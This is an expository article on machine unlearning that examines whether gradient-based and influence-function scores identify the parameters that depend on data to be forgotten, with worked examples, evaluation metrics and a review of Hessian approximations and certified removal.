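# Gradient-based influence scores and the choice of parameters to update in machine unlearning

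## Background on unlearning and dependence on training data

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model without retraining it. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organization to delete their data, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Developers may also want to remove the effect of data that they discover, after training, to be mislabeled, outdated or supplied by an attacker. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Many later methods try to find the part of the model that depends on the unwanted data and change only that part. They usually look for it with gradients, which take little computation, but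 it is far from settled whether they find the right part.

### A small network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It is built from layers, which are groups of units that work side by side on the output of the layer before. For example, a network that sorts small grey photographs into cats and dogs might have a first layer of four channels and a second layer of two neurons, one for "cat" and one for "dog". Each channel is a filter, here a 3×3 grid of nine weights plus one offset, that slides over the photograph and responds wherever the light and dark fit its weights. The network averages each channel's responses into a single number, so each neuron receives four inputs. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the products and an offset, so it has five parameters. The whole network has 4×10 + 2×5 = 50 parameters. ResNet-18, an image classifier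 common in unlearning research, has about 11 million, and large language models have billions.

The two neurons' outputs become probabilities for the two labels. The loss on a photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label: close to zero when the network is confident and right, large when it is confident and wrong. The gradient of the loss is a list of 50 numbers, one per parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter grows. Training moves all the parameters, over and over, a small step against the gradient:

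$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $L$ the average loss over some training photographs and $\eta$ the step size. Note that a gradient describes the network as it stands. It is not a record of which photographs pushed a parameter to its present value, and much of the dispute over gradient-based scores comes down to how well the one can substitute for the other.

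### Forget set, retain set and retrained reference

Suppose a network was trained on 1,000 photographs, and the owner of 20 of them wants them removed. Those 20 are the forget set, and the other 980 are the retain set. The retrained reference is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone, so it has no trace of the 20.

Training uses random starting values and a random order of examples, so retraining can produce many different networks, and definitions of unlearning therefore compare distributions. Mercuri and colleagues count a removal as exact if, for every input, the outputs have the same distribution as after retraining. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, require this match on the forget set. Both definitions compare outputs rather than parameters, which is sensible because two training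 runs from different random starts can put the same ear-detecting filter in channel one of one network and channel three of the other. For the same reason, parameter dependence, the amount by which a parameter's trained value would differ had an example been left out, only makes sense if the random choices are the same in both runs.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering the data and retraining as the most straightforward solution, but an infeasible one for current large language models. Mercuri and colleagues wrote in 2022 that training a modern deep-learning model could take several weeks and cost millions of dollars. Deletion requests also arrive one after another, and each would need its own training run. Some methods structure the original training so that a deletion requires rerunning only part of it. The methods that score parameters are approximate.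 They edit the finished model, and the result is intended to be close to a retrained one.

This leaves a gap in evaluation because, as *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) points out, the retrained reference is available only where nobody needs unlearning. Researchers get around this by using image classifiers small enough to retrain, or invented facts. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. A language model first learns them by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so a reference requires only one more fine-tuning run without the forget set. In *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn that knowledge added this late is easier to separate from the rest than knowledge from the original training, and that further fine-tuning tends to weaken it whatever the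 training objective.

### Memorization

Not every example leaves a mark that unlearning could remove. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave the standard measure of how much a model's prediction on an example owes to that same example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training algorithm, $S$ the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, and $h$ the model that one training run produces; $x_i$ is the photograph and $y_i$ its label. If 95 of 100 networks correctly label a photograph of a hairless cat after training on it, and only 15 of 100 do so after training without it, its score is 0.80. For an ordinary tabby, the counts might be 99 and 98, giving a score of 0.01, because the network can learn what it needs from the other tabby photographs. Feldman suggests treating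 a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.5. He also notes that the average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data.

Computing the score directly is impractical for large datasets. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimate that it would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples to keep the standard deviation of each estimate below 0.1. They instead trained a few thousand models on random subsets, each with 70% of the data, and compared, for every example, the models trained with it and those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32% of examples scored 0.3 or more. The high-scoring examples were a mixture of atypical pictures and mislabeled ones.

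Torkzadehmahani and colleagues note that an example with no memorization at all is already "unlearned" by any test based only on predictions. But the memorization score measures changes in predictions, not in parameters. Leaving out the tabby could shift several of the 50 parameters slightly without changing any label. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the score with another measure of memorization, based on a network's accuracy at predicting random labels for its training pictures, and reports no correlation between the two on the image set CIFAR-100.

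### From score to mask to update

Localized unlearning has two steps. A localization strategy scores the parameters and turns the scores into a mask, a list of zeros and ones. Then an unlearning objective, a loss $L_u$ whose minimization should produce forgetting, changes the parameters that have a one:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bigl(m \odot \nabla L_u(\theta)\bigr)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a parameter with a zero in the mask $m$ keeps its trained value. SalUn, a much-cited method, sets the mask to one for the parameters with the largest forget-set gradients. The budget is the fraction of mask entries that are one. In the small network, a budget of 20% allows ten parameters to change. These could be one whole channel, the entire second layer, or ten parameters scattered anywhere. Strategies differ in whether they select single parameters, channels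 or neurons, or whole layers.

According to Torkzadehmahani and colleagues, the scheme is meant to do less damage to everything else and use less computation by changing fewer weights. Its success depends on identifying the right subset. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* that the mask doesn't alter the loss function and only determines which weights can change. Any mask can therefore be combined with any objective, and five objectives recur.

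Random labeling gives each forget-set example a random wrong label and trains on it, usually together with ordinary training on the retain set. Gradient ascent updates the model to raise the loss on the forget set. Since that loss has no upper limit, running gradient ascent too long can wreck the model, and Ren and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings. Gradient difference adds to gradient ascent an ordinary training term on the retain set, to preserve the model's other behavior.

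Negative preference optimization, or NPO, tames the ascent in another way. Its loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where the average runs over the forget set, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the current model gives to the unwanted answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability before unlearning, $\beta$ a positive constant and $\sigma$ the function $1/(1+e^{-t})$. Once the current probability has fallen far below the old one, the loss flattens out near zero and the push fades. Reset followed by fine-tuning is the bluntest of the five: it throws away the trained values of the selected parameters, gives them fresh starting values and trains them again on the retain set.

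### What the usual measures can miss

Accuracy on the forget set is the simplest test, and the right target is the retrained reference's accuracy. If the forget set is a whole class, such as all the cats, the reference has never learned the label and scores about zero. If it is 20 assorted photographs, the reference will still classify the typical ones correctly, so a model that gets them all wrong has overshot the target. A model can also reach the target while still containing the information. Habbati and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy on a forgotten class was near zero, but a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, could still identify the class.

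Multiple-choice accuracy, a common metric for language models, also has problems. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* points out that a model with no memory of a fact may still reason its way to the right option, so perfect unlearning need not reduce accuracy to chance. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which moving the correct answers to option D raised the forgetting score of gradient difference from 76.0 to 100. The score changed because the model was biased in which letters it chose, even though the model itself was the same.

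Retain accuracy measures how well a model still performs after unlearning on the training data it was meant to keep, and test accuracy measures how well it performs on data outside the training set. Both are averages, so they barely change when unlearning damages a small area of related knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe models that, after unlearning material on theft, also lost material on bomb-making. They also describe models that answer a retained question correctly on its own but fail when it appears next to a forgotten question, a problem that testing retained and forgotten questions separately would not detect.

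A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. The simplest version uses the loss, which tends to be lower on training examples. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues report the share of forget-set examples that the attack classifies as unseen, and the ideal is again the reference's value. A weak attack can miss traces that a stronger one would detect, and the strongest current evaluations require training many models. Unlearning can also overshoot on privacy measures. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) gave gradient difference a forgetting score of 0.97 out of 1 on TOFU, compared with 0.31 for the reference. Its privacy score was only 0.003, because the resulting model behaved so differently on the forget set from a model never trained on that data.

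Extraction strength measures how much of a memorized text a model can finish by itself. For an answer of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it equals $1-k/T$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortest opening that makes the model produce the rest exactly. A model that completes a ten-token answer after three tokens scores 0.7, and one that needs none scores 1. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared it with other measures before and after four kinds of attack on unlearned models and judged it the most reliable.

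Dorna and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They trained 30 models on the forget-set information in various forms and 30 without it, then checked how well each measure distinguished the two groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Extraction strength scored 0.92 and the loss-based membership attack 0.93. The two measures differed much more in a второй test, which rounded the unlearned models' weights to 4 bits, a change that adds no information about the forget set. On a scale where 1 means that no signs of the forgotten content came back, extraction strength scored 0.95 and the membership attack 0.48. Extraction strength still has a weakness, because it requires the ending to match exactly. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) shows that the score drops to 0 if the model gets only the final token wrong, even though the rest of the answer is verbatim.

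These measures all test the unlearned model as it is, whereas the relearning test trains it further on other data and checks whether the forgotten content returns. Ren and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning on related but harmless text brought it back, and they conclude that such unlearning mostly hides knowledge. Dorna and colleagues use a harsher variant that trains on the forget set itself. Any model will learn from that set, so they compare the unlearned model with one trained only on the retain set and penalize the unlearned model if it learns the material faster. A pass applies only to the data and amount of training that the experimenters tried. A failure shows that something remained in the weights, but not which weights hold it.

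### Three questions

A paper that reports good unlearning with a gradient-based mask can seem to have shown that the mask found where the data left their mark. That inference runs together three separate questions:

1. Does the score track parameter dependence?
2. Is parameter dependence concentrated in a few parameters?
3. Does updating the selected parameters improve unlearning?

If the 50 parameters of the small network depended almost equally on the 20 photographs, the ten most dependent would account for little more than a fifth of the total dependence. A mask with a 20% budget would then leave most of the photographs' effect untouched, even if the score ranked every parameter correctly.

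Even if the dependence does sit in one channel, updating that channel may harm the model's performance on the other 980 photographs, which may rely on the same ten parameters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes where knowledge is stored from how much structure it shares with retained knowledge. With the data and algorithms fixed, less entangled models gave better trade-offs between forgetting and retaining under all three unlearning algorithms in the study. Unlearning can also fail because of the objective, for instance if the right parameters are trained to produce a wrong label.

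Successful unlearning is also weak evidence that a mask selected the right parameters. A masked update may beat a full one simply because it changes fewer parameters, in which case any selection of the same size would have worked. Only a random-mask control, which repeats the same unlearning with an equally large random selection, can rule this out. Habbati and colleagues complain that comparisons between complete methods rarely separate the mask's contribution from the objective's. For language models, Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier findings that success in editing or unlearning does not causally depend on targeting the parameters that localization methods identify.

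Testing whether a score tracks dependence requires a check that does not rely on another score. Boglioni and colleagues call it circular to use one attribution method to supply the "true" location, because the test then measures whether two methods agree and cannot show whether either is correct. For a network of 50 parameters, one can easily retrain without the photograph, from the same random start, and see which parameters differ. For a network with billions of parameters, almost all work relies on approximations to that experiment.

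## What influence functions predict about individual parameters

The influence function is the best-known approximation to retraining a model without a given example. Statisticians developed such measures in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. The method uses only the trained model and its training data to estimate how each parameter would change if the example were removed.

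### Deriving the formula

Let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over $n$ training examples, including any penalty on large weights, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize it. Instead of removing an example $z$ outright, Koh and Liang give it a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and look at where the minimum goes:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

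$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so both sides can be differentiated with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term changes only because the parameters move, which gives $H\,d\hat\theta_\epsilon/d\epsilon$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$, the matrix of its second derivatives. The second term gives $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, plus a part multiplied by $\epsilon$ that vanishes at $\epsilon=0$. Solving for the slope:

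$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example already carries a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. Extending the slope in a straight line to that point gives the estimate

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The right-hand side has one entry per parameter, so 50 for the cat-and-dog network. The size of each entry estimates how much that parameter depends on $z$. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. It also assumes that the slope stays roughly constant out to $-1/n$.

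Papers on influence functions usually report the predicted change in the loss on a test example, not the list itself. Koh and Liang calculate this change by multiplying each entry of the list by the matching entry of the test example's gradient and adding up the products, which gives one number for the whole network. Large parameter changes can cancel in the sum, and a parameter that has no effect on the test loss adds nothing to it. Most tests of influence functions check predicted losses or outputs, so a method can do well on them without predicting the changes in individual parameters correctly.

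### Parameters that compensate for each other

Many unlearning methods skip the Hessian and score parameters by the gradient alone. A case with two parameters shows what they can miss. Suppose that

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The gradient puts the whole score on the first parameter. But

$$H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.9\\-0.9&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.26\\-4.74\end{pmatrix}$$

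Both entries omit the factor $1/n$, which scales them equally. The second parameter has a gradient of zero but still moves almost as far as the first.

This happens because the two parameters have nearly the same effect. The loss has a curvature of 1.9 in the direction that raises both equally, but only 0.1 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so moving in the second direction barely changes the loss. When the example is removed, the first parameter rises and the second falls to compensate. In the cat-and-dog network, this could happen to the weights that one neuron puts on two channels with almost identical responses.

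The influence on a prediction can be small even when individual parameters change a lot. With the same numbers, the two changes nearly cancel for a test example with gradient (1, 1), and the predicted effect is 0.53. For a test example with gradient (1, −1), the predicted effect is 10.

When Koh and Liang dropped the Hessian from the influence calculation for a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model with a given test image of a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the 7s were in fact harmful.

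### A weight that only one photograph uses

Now take a weight $w$ attached to a feature that appears only in the hairless cat's photograph. The model is a logistic regression, which turns $w$ into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ for the correct label, and training adds a ridge penalty, a charge on large weights. The part of the total loss that involves $w$ is

$$\log(1+e^{-w})+\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2,\qquad \lambda\approx0.0001448$$

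Training raises the weight until the gradient of the photograph's loss, which has size $1-p$, balances the gradient of the penalty, which has size $\lambda w$. This happens at $w\approx6.91$, where $p=0.999$ and both gradients have size 0.001. Without the photograph, only the penalty would remain and the weight would be zero. The true change is therefore 6.91, the weight's entire value, even though the gradient of the photograph's loss is only 0.001 in size. A mask built from the largest gradients would probably leave this weight out.

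The influence function does better, but not by enough. The second derivative is $p(1-p)+\lambda\approx0.000999+0.000145=0.001144$. Dividing 0.001 by it gives a predicted change of about 0.87, which would lower the weight from 6.91 to 6.03. No factor of $1/n$ is needed because this loss is a sum rather than an average.

A Newton step on the retained data gives the right answer. It fits a quadratic to the retained loss at the current parameters and moves to its minimum. Here the retained loss is just the penalty, which is quadratic with second derivative $\lambda$, so the step is exact and has size $0.001/0.0001448\approx6.91$.

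The two methods use the same gradient and differ only in the Hessian. About 87% of the curvature in the full Hessian comes from the photograph. The influence function still includes that curvature when it estimates the effect of removing the photograph, so it underestimates how much the weight changes. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this. For models such as logistic regression, the correction multiplies the influence estimate by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$, the leverage, is the example's share of the curvature. With $h\approx0.873$, the factor is about 7.9, which raises the estimate from 0.87 to 6.91.

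Rubinstein and Hopkins compared both estimates with the results of refitting after removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five datasets of images, emails and sounds. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled version was close in essentially every case. The two estimates agreed when examples greatly outnumbered parameters. The models were all logistic regressions on fixed features, so the results don't directly carry over to deep networks. But large networks have far more parameters than examples in many settings where people want unlearning. The ordinary influence function's error is probably worst for memorized examples, which a model may fit with weights that few other examples use.

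Forget sets usually contain more than one example, and adding up the examples' separate effects introduces another error. Suppose the training set held two copies of the hairless cat. The weight would settle at about 7.52. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.61, to 6.91, so the two separate effects add up to 1.22, but removing both copies lowers it by 7.52. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that standard influence estimates always add up over a group because they use a straight-line approximation, while the effects of retraining need not add up.

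A Newton step avoids part of this problem by recalculating the Hessian for the whole group, but it isn't always accurate either. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) shows that guaranteeing good predictions after removing even a single point requires at least two Newton steps when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples.

### What approximations to the Hessian discard

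The Hessian of the cat-and-dog network has 50×50 = 2,500 entries, while that of ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, would have roughly 120 trillion. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient, and the conjugate gradient method can find $H^{-1}v$ from a series of such products by searching for the $t$ that minimizes $\frac12t^\top Ht-v^\top t$. For unlearning, one search with $v$ set to the summed gradient of the forget set gives the estimated change in every parameter. In large networks the search stops early and the answer is approximate, so many researchers replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix.

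A common replacement for the Hessian is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's outputs but treats those outputs as linear functions of the parameters. For the usual losses, it has no negative curvature. With cross-entropy loss, it equals the Fisher information matrix, which is the average outer product of the log-likelihood gradient with itself, over labels drawn from the model's predicted probabilities.

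The diagonal Fisher keeps only one number per parameter, the average squared gradient, and ignores interactions between parameters. It requires little enough computation to use on any network. But in the two-parameter example, using only the diagonal of the matrix gives a predicted change of (1, 0), because dividing a zero gradient by its diagonal entry still gives zero.

A common shortcut, which squares the gradients for the actual labels instead of labels drawn from the model, can also mislead. For the logistic weight, the proper Fisher value is $p(1-p)\approx0.001$, the same as the photograph's contribution to the Hessian. The shortcut gives $(1-p)^2=0.000001$, about a thousand times less. So the shortcut can give a low value because the model has fitted the data closely, even if the weight matters a great deal for them.

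K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps some interactions between parameters but sets those between layers to zero. It builds each layer's block from two small matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The second layer of the cat-and-dog network has ten parameters, so its block has 100 entries, which K-FAC produces from a 5×5 matrix and a 2×2 matrix with 29 entries in total. The result is exact only if a layer's inputs are unrelated to its output gradients. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, re-estimates the size of the gradients along each direction from data.

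EK-FAC still leaves out interactions between layers. If a channel's filter could shrink while a later neuron's weight on that channel grew to compensate, EK-FAC would omit that connection, just as the diagonal approximation omits connections between parameters within a layer. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) also finds that influence estimates based on EK-FAC do worse on convolutional networks than on fully connected ones. This limitation matters for unlearning research, much of which uses convolutional image classifiers.

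Researchers still disagree about how much these losses matter. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared five versions in controlled experiments by how well their scores predicted the outputs of retrained models. The full Hessian did about as well as Gauss-Newton or slightly better. Gauss-Newton without interactions between layers did worse than both, EK-FAC did worse still, and K-FAC did worst. The gaps grew with the network's depth but not its width. But in *Under the Influence* (2026), Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues report that using EK-FAC instead of K-FAC did not clearly improve results for their small language models.

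### Networks that violate the assumptions

The derivation required a minimum with upward curvature in every direction. Neural networks usually have directions in which the loss is flat or curves downward, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Flat directions make the matrix impossible to invert. The standard fix, damping, adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry before inversion.

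Damping also changes the ranking of parameters. In the two-parameter example, a damping of 0.1 turns the predicted change from (5.26, −4.74) into (2.75, −2.25). A damping of 1 gives (0.63, −0.28), and with more damping the prediction approaches a scaled-down copy of the gradient. Heavy damping therefore brings back much of the error that the Hessian was meant to correct.

Koh and Liang tested their method on a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters that had not finished training. With a damping of 0.01, predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential training examples. They measured the actual changes by removing each example and continuing training from the existing weights, rather than retraining from scratch.

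Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that this success didn't generalize well. They first tested networks trained on Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, where they could compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making networks deeper also reduced it. Since the Hessian was exact, the approximations described in the previous section can't have caused these drops.

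Basu and colleagues also compared parameter changes directly, which is rare. For each training example, they computed the overall length of the predicted change and of the actual change after retraining. The two lengths differed substantially in networks without weight decay, and in networks more than five layers deep, the predicted lengths did not even rank the examples well. Of these tests, this one is the closest to what localization needs, but a predicted change can have the correct length and still be wrong about individual parameters.

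Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer an explanation. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- Influence functions describe a small move away from the finished weights, and retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum.
- Damping penalizes any distance from the finished weights.
- If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of further training, which has nothing to do with the removed example.
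- The straight-line approximation adds an error.
- So does the approximate solution for $H^{-1}v$.

Across their experiments, the first three caused most of the mismatch. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It is the set of parameters that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\frac1nL(z,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

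where $\theta^s$ are the finished weights and $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the finished network's prediction. In words, the PBRF raises the loss on $z$ while keeping the other predictions and the weights close to what they were. The table gives the correlation of influence estimates with three versions of the "true" change in test loss, for networks trained on handwritten digits.

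| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training without the example | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each correlation comes from removing 20 random examples one at a time, so the first two columns are noisy, but their contrast with the third is too large to be chance. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) still described the reason for the fragility as unclear, but in practice researchers have largely accepted the reinterpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse and colleagues, 2023) uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix with the PBRF as its stated target, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) gives the same justification.

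The PBRF may be good enough for finding mislabeled examples, one of the uses Bae and colleagues have in mind. It is less useful for studying parameter dependence, which is defined by retraining, so a poor match with retraining is a failure there. However, the PBRF is close to what an unlearning method tries to do to a finished network, which is to raise the loss on the forget set and leave everything else alone. An influence vector could therefore be a reasonable guide to which parameters to edit, even if it poorly reflects which ones the example shaped.

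Sindlinger and colleagues recently tested whether influence functions find the right training examples in language models. They trained pairs of models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without certain sentences, such as those containing "himself". Comparing the two let them confirm that the first model had learned the relevant grammar from those sentences. The sentences with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the grammatical feature in question. These results are moderately encouraging for using influence functions to find training examples, but the study did not test individual parameters.

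### Following the training run

Some methods deal with unfinished training by following the run step by step. Suppose each training step is $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla R(\theta_t)$, and let $d_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change as the weight of example $z$ is reduced. Differentiating the training step gives

$$d_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,d_t+\eta\nabla L(z,\theta_t),\qquad d_0=0$$

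where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ the Hessian at step $t$. Removing $z$ then changes the final parameters by about $d_T/n$, where $T$ is the last step. Each step adds the example's current gradient, and later steps shrink or redirect what earlier ones added. If the gradient and the Hessian stayed constant, $d_t$ would settle at $H^{-1}\nabla L$, which is the ordinary influence function.

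This calculation doesn't require a minimum, and it includes gradients from earlier in training that have since shrunk. For the logistic weight, the photograph's gradient has a size of 0.5 when the weight is zero and 0.001 at the end of training. But the calculation still assumes an infinitesimal change in the example's weight in the loss, so if training runs until the logistic weight converges, the result is again 0.87 rather than 6.91.

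Sindlinger and colleagues note that two methods of this type, SOURCE and MAGIC, could more closely match the effect of leaving an example out of training, but they didn't test either because both scale poorly to many queries. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) takes a related approach and measures influence at many points during training. These methods require information from the training run, so a developer who has only the finished weights can't use them.

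### Random seeds and single coordinates

All of this assumes that each parameter changes by a definite amount, which an estimate could get right or wrong. This only makes sense if both training runs use the same random choices.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* replaces the removed example with zeros instead of deleting it, which keeps the other examples in their places, but the result then describes only one run. Bae and colleagues retrained networks from scratch with the original starting values, and the changes in test loss still had little relation to the influence estimates. Basu and colleagues report that on ImageNet even leave-one-out retraining gave noisy values. So when a single weight changes after retraining, it is difficult to tell how much of the change is due to the missing example and how much to small differences that grew during training.

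The alternative of averaging over many random starts removes the differences between individual channels that localization is meant to find. In any one run, a single channel of the cat-and-dog network might hold nearly everything the network learned from the hairless cat. But the same filter can end up in any of the four channels, so all four have the same average dependence on the hairless cat over many runs. Averages can still distinguish layers, because each layer keeps its position in every run, and the "cat" neuron from the "dog" neuron, because the labels fix their roles.

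One could also ask how the weights of this finished network would move if training continued without the example. Each channel would then keep its role. This question is closer to what influence functions estimate, although the table shows that their estimates are often poor. Its drawback is that it no longer compares the network with one that never saw the example.

### Unlearning without a mask

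Several unlearning methods use the same mathematics but change all the parameters, which avoids the problem of single parameters. In *certified removal*, the developer guarantees that the resulting model is statistically hard to distinguish from a retrained one. More precisely, for any set of possible models, the probability that removal produces a model in the set must be within a factor $e^{\kappa}$ of the probability that retraining does, where $\kappa$ is a small number chosen in advance.

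Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, achieve this for linear models with a ridge penalty. They apply one Newton step to every weight, using the Hessian of the retained data. They refer to this update as the influence function as well, but it corresponds to the step that gave 6.91 in the logistic example and not to the one that gave 0.87. For least-squares regression the step is exact. For logistic regression it leaves an error, and they prove an upper limit on the remaining gradient of

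$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)}$$

where $C$ limits the gradient of any single example, $\gamma$ limits how fast the curvature changes and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. This can be very loose. With inputs of length at most 1, $C=1$ and $\gamma=1/4$, so 1,000 examples and $\lambda=0.01$ give a limit of about 10, ten times the largest possible gradient of a single example. Guo and colleagues therefore also derive a tighter limit that depends on the actual data.

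Keeping the error small is not enough for the guarantee, because the error's direction could reveal what was removed. To hide the error, they add a large enough random term to the loss during the original training. In their example, each training point determines its own weight in a linear model. If removal leaves that weight small but not zero, anyone who inspects it can tell that the point was in the training data. The logistic weight at 6.03 would be an extreme case.

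*Fisher forgetting*, from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar and colleagues, 2019), adds random noise to all the weights of a deep network. It adds more noise to weights with low Fisher information on the retained data, where a change should do little harm to those data. One experiment used it to remove 100 images from a ResNet trained on a ten-class image set. The retrained reference misclassified 29.0% of the removed images, none of the retained images and 18.2% of the test images. After Fisher forgetting, the error rates were 17.7%, 10.4% and 24.5%, so the network forgot less than it should have and was noticeably less accurate on the retained and test images. Removing a whole class went better, with an error of 100% on the removed class, as in the reference, and 0.2% on the retained data.

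*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) introduces datamodel matching, which uses data attribution (methods that predict how changes to the training set affect a model) to predict the retrained reference's outputs. It then fine-tunes the trained network until its outputs match those predictions, without estimating changes in parameters.

In a post about datamodel matching, Georgiev, Park and colleagues describe a weakness of gradient ascent that the method is meant to fix. Ordinary methods provide no way to know the loss that the retrained reference would have on each forget-set example. Examples reach these target losses at different times, so no single stopping point is right for all of them. Datamodel matching supplies a target for each example. It depends on the attribution method's accuracy, but only in predicting outputs.

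### Gradient norms during training

There is one setting in which gradients do give a proven limit on dependence. In noisy gradient descent, training adds random noise to the parameters at every step, so it produces a probability distribution over final weights. Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, compare this distribution for training with and without an example $x$. They use the Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart:

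$$D_\alpha\left(\nu_D\,\Vert\,\nu_{D\setminus x}\right)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_{t,\alpha}\,\ln\mathbb{E}\left[f_{t,\alpha}\left(\lVert\nabla L(x,\theta_t)\rVert\right)\right]$$

The left side compares the weights after $T$ steps on the full dataset $D$ with the weights after $T$ steps on $D$ without $x$. The right side is the *per-instance privacy loss* of $x$. The factors $C_{t,\alpha}$ don't depend on the example, and $f_{t,\alpha}$ increases with the length of the example's gradient. An example with a short gradient shifts a step only slightly, and the noise masks the shift. If its gradients were short throughout training, the final weights can't depend on it much. Short gradients at the end of training don't show this, since the photograph in the logistic weight example had a gradient of 0.001 by then.

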